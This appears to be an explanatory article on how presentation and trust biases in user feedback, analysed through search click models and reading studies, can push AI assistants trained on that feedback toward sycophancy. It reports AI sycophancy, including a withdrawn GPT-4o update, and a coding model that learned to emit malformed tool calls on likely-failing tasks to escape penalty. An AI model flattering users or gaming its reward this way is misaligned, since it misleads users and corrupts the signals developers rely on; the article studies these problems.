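# Presentation bias in user feedback and how it makes AI assistants sycophantic

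## What does an assistant learn from its users' reactions?

Presentation bias in user feedback is the effect that an answer's look and manner have on users' reactions, apart from the effect of its quality. Researchers first described it in web search, where people click the top result partly because it is at the top. It matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT because developers collect users' reactions and use some of them to shape the next version. If people reward an answer for its confidence or warmth as well as its truth, an assistant trained on those rewards may drift towards sycophancy, which means telling people what they like to hear.

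### How reactions enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. After that, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

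Human raters can't keep up with the number of answers a training run produces, so a second model, called a reward model, does much of the rating. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to recorded human judgements, most often choices between two answers to the same prompt. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the other answer shown, and both may have been wrong.

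A reward model can also learn from single answers, each labeled yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled a million answers from Meta's chatbot by whether a user had put a heart on them, then trained a classifier to predict the probability of a heart. They call this classifier P[Love].

The last step moves the assistant towards high scores. In the usual notation, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, follow in outline, training looks for the assistant π that maximises

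average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the answer that π gives to it, and r is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for straying from π₀, the assistant as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. Han and colleagues did this in a simple way: for each prompt they sampled four answers, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the assistant on it, over some ten thousand steps.

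Truth appears nowhere in the formula. It gets in only through r, and r is only as good as the judgements behind it.

### What users do and what developers infer

Some of those judgements come from paid annotators. The rest come from users, who mostly are not trying to judge anything. Implicit feedback is evidence of approval that a developer infers from what people do, such as copying an answer or abandoning it. A thumb or a heart is an explicit verdict that the user volunteers, although several papers, including Han and colleagues', also call it implicit feedback. The term "engagement signal" covers both implicit feedback and explicit verdicts, along with measures of usage.

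| Signal | What the user did | What the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Pressed a button under the answer | The answer was good, or something went wrong |
| Emoji reaction | Held a finger on the answer and picked a heart | The user liked it |
| Copying | Took text from the answer | The text was useful enough to use elsewhere |
| Regenerating | Asked for another answer to the same prompt | The first answer fell short |
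| Follow-up message | Praised, rephrased, corrected, asked for more, or moved on | The user was satisfied, or met a particular fault |
| Retention | Came back the next day, week or month | The assistant is worth coming back to |
| A/B test | Used whichever of two versions chance assigned | The version with the better totals is the better one |

Each inference in the right-hand column is a guess, and the guesses differ a good deal in quality.

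Thumbs and hearts are easy to interpret but very rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) estimates that 1–3% of users give thumbs. At Meta, about one message in a thousand received a heart. Those messages were not a random sample, because hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a friendly note.

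Users copy responses more often in some settings than in others, so not copying is weak evidence that a user was dissatisfied. Wang and colleagues point out that a user may copy a satisfying answer to a factual question into a document, but hardly anyone copies casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it. Coding tools provide a clearer signal because the user must either accept or reject each suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training a code-completion model on that choice, in a product that handles over 400 million requests a day.

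Chat has little that corresponds to a click on a search result. To find a substitute, Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid participants as they read answers. With this data, a reward model picked the answer the participant preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model given only the text and 50% for guessing. Behaviour therefore carries information about preference. However, the participants were reading about subjects they did not know well, so their preferences are weak evidence about which answer was right.

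Follow-up messages contain more information than a tapped rating, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. They sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The praise was suspect because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read those prompts, they found users congratulating a model for not refusing an improper request.

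Users' complaints seem to be a more useful signal, because they can help a model fix errors it would otherwise miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked a small model to improve them. It fixed 43% of the errors unaided and 78% when it also saw a simulated user's complaint. With complaints from real conversations, the rate rose from 26% to 53%, but this result is less certain because the automatic judge that scored the repairs agreed only weakly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified 48% of them as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The others depended on the user's tastes or circumstances, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it has to be vegan.

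Retention is the signal least tied to any single answer. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return because returning shows that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week; for thumbs up the figure was 5%. They took this as a reason to train on hearts, but the result is a correlation between two forms of liking, and people also come back to things that flatter them.

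### Training, choosing and monitoring

Developers put these signals to three uses, and a bias in the signal does different damage in each.

In training, the signal sets the reward. One example is P[Love], and another is Composer, a coding model made by Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and ships the result, as often as every five hours. This directly pushes the model toward whatever the signal rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. Composer calls software tools as it works, and its developers at first discarded every example with a malformed call. The model learned to make malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for them. The problem was that some cases produced no feedback,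 which recurs throughout the study of user reactions.

Developers also use reactions in a separate step, to choose between finished models. OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Han and colleagues found that they could often predict the outcome of such a test in advance. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts once real users had the model. They recommend holding back releases that score badly, and checking helpfulness, factuality and safety separately. The correlation is strong, but it measures only how well the score predicts hearts, and their own inspection suggested that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

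After release, the developer monitors users' reactions for signs of trouble, as OpenAI did in the days before it withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT‑4o model in April 2025. A biased signal probably does the least harm in monitoring, because a person looks into a sudden change before anyone retrains the model. A slow rise in flattery would be harder to catch, because on the dashboard it might look like an improvement.

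A developer could remove all presentation bias from the training data and still reintroduce it by using raw thumbs-up rates to choose which candidate to release.

### Sycophancy and presentation bias

According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition of sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues, who describe it as a language model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition fits factual questions but leaves out cases such as praising a poor business plan without saying anything false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a wider definition that does not require a factual error and does not count warmth, politeness or honest agreement alone as sycophancy. From here on, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction.

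Presentation bias originally meant the effect of a search result's position, as distinct from its relevance, on a user's decision to click. Radlinski and Joachims defined it this way in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. On a search engine they built for scientific papers, users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than they had clicked the fifth. *Beyond position bias* (2010) extended the idea to how a result reads, with experiments on Google in which more attractive titles drew clicks by making results seem more relevant than they were. This extension makes the concept useful for chat, where there is usually one answer on the screen and no ranking.

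Suppose a shopkeeper plans to cut a $100 price by 20% for a sale and then raise it by 20% afterwards, and asks an assistant to confirm that this brings the price back to $100. A sycophantic reply calls the plan well thought out and confirms the figure. Another reply explains that the sale price is $80 and that raising it by 20% adds only $16, so the price will end at $96. If the shopkeeper puts a heart on the first reply but would not have put one on the second, the log will record the wrong answer as a success.

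Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing three quantities. *Observed feedback* is what the log records, in this case a heart. *Considered preference* is what the user would prefer after reading the whole reply carefully. *Correctness* is whether the reply is right, and the right figure here is $96. The shopkeeper would very likely prefer the correct reply after careful reading, because the figure will go on the price tags, but considered preference and correctness can differ. A careful reader who cannot do percentages might still prefer the praise. And if two replies both gave $96, most people would choose the kinder one without making any mistake.

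Wang and colleagues write Y = Y\* × T, where Y is the observed feedback, Y\* is the user's true preference, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to react and 0 if not. A copy is recorded only when the user is both satisfied and disposed to react, so a missing copy may mean dislike or only silence. The equation explains silence well, but it allows a positive reaction only when the true preference is positive. It therefore can't explain the shopkeeper's heart, unless a moment's pleasure counts as true preference.

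It is harder to say how far approval and accuracy diverge in practice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, from "objective" to strongly sycophantic, and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the model with no special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated the objective version lowest for both satisfaction and respect, giving it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. The more sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the model with no special instructions, which was already quite agreeable. However, the study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and its instructions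 changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Correcting for that ambiguity would require measuring how much presentation inflates feedback and removing the inflation before the feedback reaches a reward model. In search, an engineer can move the same page from fifth place to first and count the extra clicks, and later statistical models of clicking depend on comparisons of this kind. Presentation is harder to separate from content in a chat reply. The first reply to the shopkeeper would still be wrong without its praise, and adding the same praise to the correction would tell the shopkeeper that a mistaken plan was well thought out.

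## How did search research separate attention and trust from relevance?

A log of clicks on search results contains two kinds of error. A useful page may get no click because nobody looked at it (a missed positive), and a poor page may get a click because its title or position on the screen made it seem useful (a false positive). Neither error can be detected from the log, because a missed positive looks like any other unclicked page and a false positive looks like any other click.

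To find these errors, researchers built click models. A click model is a formula for the probability of a click, based on factors the log doesn't record, such as whether the user looked at the result and whether the page was relevant, meaning that it met the need behind the query. Click models are still widely used. *CLAX* (2025), which presents software for fitting them, lists uses from predicting advert clicks to simulating users.

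### What people look at and what they click

The models required evidence about where people look. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates searching with Google. Five of the students' ten questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and the other five asked for a fact, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students chose their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. The eye-tracker recorded fixations, steady gazes of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read.

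In the first phase, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, the students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked at lower results less often, with another drop after about the sixth result, where they had to scroll.

That gap might simply reflect that Google usually puts the best page first. To test this, the researchers ran a second phase with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable recordings. A proxy server between each student and Google controlled the order of the results. Six of the 16 students saw Google's own order (the "normal" condition), five saw the top two results exchanged ("swapped"), and five saw all the results on the page in reverse order ("reversed"). None of the students suspected anything. Judges also ranked the results by how promising they looked.

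The students who got reversed pages still looked at more results, and the average rank of the result they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same pages regardless of position, the average on a page of ten would have been about 8.3. Relevance therefore moved their clicks down the page, but the order of presentation kept most of them near the top.

The students also chose less relevant results when the order was reversed. Among clicks on the first five places, the judges had ranked the chosen result 2.67 on average in the normal and swapped conditions, and 3.27 in the reversed condition. Joachims and colleagues call this "quality bias", meaning that when the surrounding results are poor, people click on a result they would otherwise have skipped. The students clicked less often in the reversed condition, at 0.64 clicks per query against 0.80, so some of them did give up.

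Joachims and colleagues proposed treating a click as a comparison between results rather than a verdict on one page. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the third is probably better than the second. Comparisons of this type agreed with the judges 81% of the time in the first phase, when two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. However, the method only produces evidence that a lower result beats a higher one. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) pointed out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that a ranking system that learns from such pairs tends to reverse the existing order. The opposite rule, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, only produces evidence that a higher result beats a lower one. Under that rule, even a user who always clicked the first link without considering the results would have matched the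 judges in 62% of cases.

### The position-based model

A probability for each result avoids both problems, because it allows a click to count for more in some places than in others. In the position-based model, a user clicks a result only after looking at it and finding it relevant, and the chance of looking depends only on rank:

P(click) = θₖ · γ

Here θₖ is the chance that the user examines the result at rank k, and γ is the chance that the page is relevant to the query. Relevance is a probability because people who type the same words often want different things.

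Suppose that everyone looks at the first result and three users in ten look at the fifth. A page with a relevance of 0.6 in fifth place will get a click in 18% of searches, while a page with a relevance of 0.3 in first place will get one in 30%. An engine that ranks pages by clicks will keep the worse page on top, and new clicks will continue to favor it. Inverse propensity scoring is based on dividing a page's click rate by the share of users who look at its position. For the better page, dividing 18% by 0.3 gives 60%, the rate at which people would have clicked it if it had been first.

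θ is hard to estimate. Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, explain that the average click rate at each rank is a wrong estimate because the engine has already moved better pages to the top, so the average at rank 1 combines more attention with higher quality. To separate the two, an engineer needs to see the same page at different ranks. If every page stayed at its own rank, the engineer could not tell, even with unlimited data, whether a popular first result got its clicks because of its position or its content. Search engines move some pages between ranks by accident, because their rankings change all the time, and an engineer can create more variation by swapping results on purpose.

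In this model, users never click an irrelevant page, even after looking at it, so the only error the formula can describe is a relevant page that gets no click.

### The cascade model

The position-based model also treats clicks on each result as independent of the other results. Chapelle and Zhang give the example of two equally relevant pages at the top of a list. A user clicks the first, finds what he needs and leaves. Rank only partly explains why the second page gets no click, since the user would have gone on to it if the first had been useless.

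The cascade model builds this in. The user reads from the top, decides on each result before going to the next, and stops at the first click. For the result at rank i to get the click, the user must have passed over everything above it:

P(click at rank i) = γᵢ · (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) … (1 − γᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a page with a relevance of 0.6 is ranked third. If the two pages above it each have a relevance of 0.8, the user reaches it in 4% of searches and clicks it in 2.4%. If they each have a relevance of 0.1, the user reaches it in 81% of searches and clicks it in 48.6%. The click rates differ by a factor of about twenty, although the page and its rank are the same. A position-based model uses the same θ₃ in both cases, so it will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

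In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) tested the cascade model by altering a major search engine's rankings and recording how clicks changed. They compared four hypotheses about position bias, along with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that here added a term for rank to a term for the page. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. Two of its rivals, that some users click on rank 1 whatever is there and that attention fades from rank to rank, did not fit the data well.

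The cascade model did less well further down the list. *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search* (Guo, Liu and Wang, 2009) attributes this mostly to the model's assumption that a user clicks once and never returns. If every result has a relevance of 0.3, the model predicts that only 4% of users reach the tenth. Real users click a result, find it unhelpful and return to the list, so they see the lower results more often than the model predicts.

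Their own model adds one number per rank, λ, for the chance that a user who has clicked there returns to read on. The chance of examining rank i becomes the product, over every rank j above it, of

1 − γⱼ + λⱼγⱼ

If every λ is 0, this is the cascade model. If every λ is 1, users always read every result and there is no position bias. Guo and colleagues estimated a page's relevance as its clicks divided by the number of times it appeared at or above the last click in a search. They left out appearances below the last click because the user may not have seen the page, so the lack of a click shouldn't be counted as a rejection.

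The new model was fitted on half of a set of 8.8 million searches from July 2008, all with at least one click, and tested on the other half. Searches in the test half averaged 1.14 clicks, so the cascade model's assumption of a single click was a reasonable approximation, though the rarest queries averaged 1.31. On the test data, the new model assigned the recorded clicks about 8% higher probability per search than a model that assumes users read every result. It did slightly worse for queries with fewer than about thirty searches, which provided too little data to estimate relevance well.

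The top-to-bottom reading order is also an approximation. The students in Joachims and colleagues' study did move down the page on average. Before a click on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74%. But they had also looked at the fourth 48% of the time, and in 57% of clicks on the first result they had already looked at the second, so they were comparing results, which a strict cascade rules out. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post by a former member of Amazon's personalisation team, adds that people click the last result on a page more than one would expect, because they often jump to the bottom.

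### Attracted by the title, satisfied by the page

A user decides whether to click before seeing the page, based only on a caption made up of a title, a web address and a few lines of text. A relevance estimate from clicks alone therefore measures how relevant the page *looks*.

Chapelle and Zhang divided relevance into two probabilities for this reason. One, a, is the chance that a user who examines the caption clicks on it. The other, s, is the chance that a user who has clicked is satisfied by the page. Relevance is their product:

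relevance = a · s

A page with a tempting caption (a = 0.8) and thin content (s = 0.25) has a relevance of 0.2. A page with a dull caption (a = 0.4) and good content (s = 0.9) has a relevance of 0.36, though it gets half as many clicks from the people who see it. This click model was an early attempt to describe false positives, and Chapelle and Zhang believed it was the first to try to estimate actual relevance.

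The log doesn't record satisfaction, so Chapelle and Zhang inferred it from what the user did next. In their model, a satisfied user stops, while an unsatisfied one goes on to the next result with a fixed probability and otherwise gives up. They tried different values for that probability on 58 million searches from the British market and got the best predictions at 0.9, which means that users are persistent. To check the model, they took pages that had appeared both at rank 1 and elsewhere, hid the searches in which the page came first, and used the rest to predict its click rate at rank 1. Their model made smaller errors than the position-based and cascade models.

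That test checks a, which measures how strongly the caption attracts clicks. Chapelle and Zhang say that the quality of s is hard to assess. More data alone would not solve this problem, because the model counts users as satisfied when they stop searching, even if they stopped because they believed a wrong answer. The model can therefore detect pages that disappoint people but not pages that mislead them.

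### Trust bias

In the eye-tracking study, students clicked the first result more often than the second, even though they looked at both about equally often. A difference in attention therefore cannot explain much of the gap. The judges' ratings make it possible to check whether a difference in quality can.

Joachims and colleagues looked at the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. In the normal condition, when the judges preferred the first result, the students clicked it 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second, the students clicked it only 2 times out of 7. If the students had chosen on quality alone, they should have clicked the better result about as often in either position.

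Seven cases from half a dozen students is a small sample. Also, when Google puts the worse page first, that page may be only slightly worse, so choosing it is barely a mistake. The swapped condition helps address this second problem because it put Google's second result first. In that condition, students chose the result the judges preferred 15 times out of 16 when it was in first place, but only 7 times out of 17 when it was in second. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people trust the engine to put the better result first, and called this effect trust bias.

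It took fourteen years for someone to give trust bias a formula of its own. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, kept the position-based model's θ and changed what happens once the user has looked:

P(click) = θₖ · [ε⁺ₖ · γ + ε⁻ₖ · (1 − γ)]

The term ε⁺ₖ is the chance that a user who examines a result at rank k clicks it if it is relevant, and ε⁻ₖ is the chance if it is irrelevant. Setting ε⁺ to 1 and ε⁻ to 0 gives the position-based model.

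Suppose a page has a 20% chance of being relevant and users always click a relevant result they see. At rank 1, all users look at the result, and 30% click it if it is irrelevant. The click rate is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 44%. At rank 5, half of users look, and only 5% of those click an irrelevant result. The click rate is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or 12%. Dividing each click rate by the chance of examination gives 44% and 24%, both above the true 20%. The division corrects for relevant results that users didn't see, but not for clicks on irrelevant ones. Affine correction subtracts the expected clicks on irrelevant results before dividing.

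Trust can also distort an estimate of attention. In the example, someone who fitted the position-based model to the two click rates would divide 12 by 44 and conclude that about 27% of users look at rank 5, when half of them do. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data, where their estimates of how often people look at the lower ranks rose once they allowed for trust.

Swapping results between ranks can measure θ in the position-based model, but it can't separate θ from ε⁻. A page that moves from fifth place to first gains both attention and trust, and the log shows only their combined effect. Agarwal and colleagues used expectation-maximisation instead. This method starts with a guess at every quantity in the formula and calculates, for each result in the log, the probability that the user looked at it and that it was relevant. With the figures above, a clicked page has a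 45% chance of being relevant at rank 1 and an 83% chance at rank 5. The method then recalculates every quantity from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In private search, the same query and document seldom occur together twice, so a further model predicted relevance from features of the pair.

They used two weeks of searches from May 2018, fitting the models on the first week and testing them on the second. The searches came in three sets, from Gmail, Google Drive and heavy users of Gmail search. These services show five or six results in a panel that closes when the user clicks, so each search has at most one click. On all three sets, the trust model predicted the second week's clicks better than the position-based model, improving the usual measure of fit by 3.2% to 4.8%.

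The estimated chance of clicking a relevant result after looking at it hardly varied with rank, so a low rank did not make people reject good results they had seen. The chance of clicking an irrelevant result was much higher at the top of the list than lower down, and it fell most steeply in Drive. In these services, nearly all errors of trust were therefore clicks on irrelevant results, concentrated at the top of the list.

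This result is only as credible as the model behind it. Agarwal and colleagues had millions of searches, but they inferred which emails were relevant from the same clicks they were trying to correct, whereas the eye-tracking study had few clicks but used judges to assess relevance independently. They also ran a live test in Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each version. Compared with a ranking system whose corrections came from random swaps, one trained with the trust model raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33%, give or take 0.28. A system trained with the position-based model, fitted to ordinary logs, raised it by 0.26%, give or take 0.40. The trust model's gain is probably real, but it is small, and the test does not show that it beats the position-based model.

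Results from web search are less encouraging. In *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Hager (2026) tested methods for correcting click bias on a large set of logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and found little or no improvement. Hager also found that a model could predict clicks well without ranking pages well, as judged by human annotators. Accurate click prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which pages are relevant.

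### Attractive results

An engineer can change a page's rank without changing the page, but the title moves with it. If the title attracts clicks the page doesn't deserve, it does so at every rank, and both the position-based model and the trust model will attribute those clicks to relevance.

To isolate a caption's effect on clicks, researchers have to change the caption without changing the page. The Google experiments on attractive titles in *Beyond position bias* did this with bold type, which search engines use to highlight words in a caption. *Google on presentation bias in search* describes A/B tests of how bolding terms in titles and abstracts changed the click rate. Bold type adds nothing to the page itself, so the extra clicks on titles with more bold words count as false positives. In the trust model, this means that ε⁻ depends on the caption as well as the rank.

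Wording can have the same effect as typography. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, by White and Horvitz, studied people who typed symptoms such as "chest pain" into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The researchers sorted captions by whether they mentioned a serious illness such as heart failure, a harmless explanation such as caffeine withdrawal, both, or neither. They had mouse-pointer records for 2,070 of these searches, and they treated a pointer resting on a caption for one to thirty seconds as a sign that the user was reading it. They sampled equally from all ten result positions so that rank would not affect the comparison.

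Users kept the pointer on captions that mentioned only a serious illness for 9.1 seconds in total, against 4.8 seconds for captions that mentioned neither a serious illness nor a harmless explanation. They then clicked 28.5% of the captions with only a serious illness, 10.6% of those with neither, and 9.4% of those with only a harmless explanation. The alarming words therefore mattered, not just any medical term. They seem to affect both how long people look and whether they click after looking.

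This evidence is weaker than the evidence from bold type, because White and Horvitz compared different captions for different pages, and some of the extra clicks on alarming captions may have been deserved. The pages with those captions were also more alarming, with 44% mentioning a serious illness before a harmless one, compared with 19% of the other pages. And a person with chest pain has a good reason to read about heart attacks first, even if the likely cause is heartburn.

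White and Horvitz also found that the alarming captions clustered near the top of Bing's results, even though serious illnesses appeared in the text of the pages themselves about equally often at every rank. One explanation is that people had clicked the alarming captions more, and Bing had learned from those clicks to rank the results higher. White and Horvitz could not confirm this because they had no access to the weights in Bing's ranking formula at the time. If this explanation is right, the two kinds of error reinforce each other. An attractive caption produces false positives, which raise the result's rank. The higher rank then brings the result more attention and trust, while the pages pushed down collect missed positives.

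The table sorts these effects by the part of the formula they change. The chance of being seen is θ, and the chance of being wrongly approved is ε⁻.

| Effect | Chance of being seen | Chance of being wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias (a low rank) | Falls | Unchanged |
| Cascade (good results higher up) | Falls | Unchanged |
| Trust bias (a high rank) | Unchanged | Rises |
| Quality bias (poor results all round) | Rises for low ranks | Rises |
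| Bold words in the title | Not measured separately | Rises |
| Alarming words in the caption | Probably rises | Probably rises |

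## What decides whether a reply is read and reacted to?

A chat assistant usually shows one reply, so it has no direct counterpart to rank, which is central to most click models. Attention instead varies within the reply, because people read the opening and may not reach the end. After reading, most people do nothing that a developer could count as approval or complaint. A reply's propensity therefore depends on how much of it people read and whether they are inclined to react.

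Inattention produces only missed positives in search, but in chat it can also produce false positives, because a thumb or a heart applies to the whole reply, including the paragraphs the user skipped. For example, a user who stops reading before a mistake may approve the reply that contains it.

### The cascade model inside a reply

The cascade model, in which the user reads from the top and stops once satisfied, carries over if paragraphs take the place of results. In the simplest version, a reader stops after each paragraph with the same probability q, and reaching paragraph k means having gone on k − 1 times:

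P(reach paragraph k) = (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹

If q is 0.2, 80% of readers reach the second paragraph, 51% the fourth and 33% the sixth. Suppose the shopkeeper asks for advice on running a sale and gets six paragraphs with a wrong price in the last, and half of the people who read the price notice the mistake and withhold their approval. The mistake then lowers the reply's approval by about 16%, compared with 50% if it had been in the first paragraph. Training on approval would therefore penalize an error in the first paragraph about three times as much as the same error in the sixth. It would also give a useful warning only a third as much credit in the sixth paragraph as in the first.

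These figures depend heavily on q. At 0.1, 59% of readers reach the sixth paragraph, and at 0.4 only 8% do. A constant q also ignores why users stop in the original model, which is that they have found what they wanted. If the first paragraph seems to settle the question, perhaps 60% of readers stop there, and if q is 0.2 after that, 16% reach the sixth. Opening with a direct answer serves readers well if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, most of them will miss a correction lower down.

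### How far people read

Evidence on how people read AI-written text is thin, and much of it comes from people paid to read.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of skipping. In it, 300 paid annotators saw a prompt and two replies, all blurred, and had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs. The annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a reply but skipped more and more towards the end, and they often chose before they had finished reading. They did this even though the replies averaged only about 140 words and the instructions told them to read both carefully. However, uncovering text with a mouse is slow, which may have made them give up sooner than they would on an ordinary screen.

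De Langis and colleagues found that annotators skipped more of the reply they rejected than of the one they chose, and suspect that people recognize the weaker reply early and stop reading. Chang and colleagues, who tracked gaze and mouse movements, found that the further participants read into a reply, the more likely they were to prefer it. Neither study controlled how far people read, so it isn't clear how much reading further led people to prefer a reply and how much they read further because they already preferred it.

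Skimming did not seem to make the annotators less consistent. Pairs who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. But two people who both stop before an error will agree, so agreement is a poor test of whether skimming does harm.

Chang and colleagues' participants also paid more attention to the early part of a reply than to the rest. They soon reached the end of a short reply and went back over it, but spent more of their time near the top of a longer one. As in search, they often jumped backward and forward, so a strict cascade doesn't describe their reading exactly. Some participants barely read the reply, and the true share of such people is probably higher, because the researchers screened workers partly by how much of the text they had viewed.

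In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) precisely tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged pairs of replies. The researchers selected texts that suited their display, so the data are a poor guide to long replies that people have to scroll through.

AI summaries at the top of search pages are closer to ordinary use. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, gave 36 people ten search tasks on copies of Google's results page, with an AI Overview above the usual ten links. People looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds on average and at all the links together for 14.8 seconds, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. The first link got 9% of the looking time, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with links alone. The two studies used different participants and pages, but the overview seems to have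 taken over the first link's privileged position.

The part of the page visible without scrolling got about four times as much looking time as the rest, though it made up only 44% of the page. Allawati and colleagues treated the overview as a single block, so we can't tell from their figures where in it people stopped. They report that people looked at it for 170 milliseconds per word, less than the average fixation of 232 milliseconds. Readers normally skip short words, so people may have read most of the overview, or they may have read the top closely and glanced at the rest.

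Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* used screen recordings of 70 people and reports a median scroll depth of 30% among those who looked at an overview for at least five seconds. With the text divided into ten equal parts, that median corresponds to a q of about 0.2 per part. This estimate is unreliable because the source is a sponsored newsletter for search marketers and also gives an impossible mean depth of 75%. If half the readers got no further than 30%, the mean can't exceed 65%. The averages by task are more plausible, at 52% for health questions and 34% for discount codes, and they suggest that people read further when a mistake would have worse consequences.

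Earlier turns in the conversation can also affect how long people spend reviewing a reply. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed a reply for an average of 80.7 seconds before evaluating it, but for only 55.0 seconds if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions. When it had asked questions, review time did not differ significantly between replies that followed the user's constraints and replies that broke them. The questions may have persuaded people that the assistant had understood them and that its reply needed less checking. They may also have helped people work out what to check for, in which case the shorter review did no harm.

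Together these studies support the cascade's general pattern, in which attention is concentrated near the top. They don't establish a value of q for ordinary chat, so 0.2 is still only an illustration.

### Who reacts, and to what

A complaint about a late error enters the log only if the user reaches the error, notices it and bothers to react. If a third of readers reach the sixth paragraph, half of those notice the error, and 2% of those who notice press thumbs down, one reader in 300 will complain. If an equally visible error were in the first paragraph, and every reader got that far, one in 100 would complain. Both rates are so low that a developer could easily mistake the lack of complaints for satisfaction.

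A user who closes the window without reacting to a reply is often satisfied, but may instead have given up, and the log looks the same in both cases.

The chance of a reaction also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues contrast facts, which users copy, with conversation, which they don't, but did not measure this difference in usage logs. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied with each kind of reply, and that 40% of satisfied users copy a factual answer while 1% copy a conversational reply. Users would then copy 24% of factual answers and 0.6% of conversational replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure would rate the factual answers forty times as high, although users were equally satisfied with both. An assistant trained on that score might start responding to small talk with factual reference material.

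Hearts at Meta skew the other way, towards emotional and personal conversations. Counting hearts as well as copies would cover more kinds of conversation, but the two signals still wouldn't be comparable. To compare them, a developer would need to know how often a satisfied user reacts in each kind of task, and the log doesn't record satisfaction.

### What follow-up messages reveal

People who got what they wanted have less reason to write again, so follow-up messages come from a selected group.

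Liu and colleagues studied two collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models free of charge in return for sharing their logs, mostly for everyday tasks. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, and has more requests that are odd or badly defined. In the conversations they labelled by hand, 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat contained feedback, compared with 43 of 74 in LMSYS. From the fifth message on, 85 of 86 messages in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS contained feedback.

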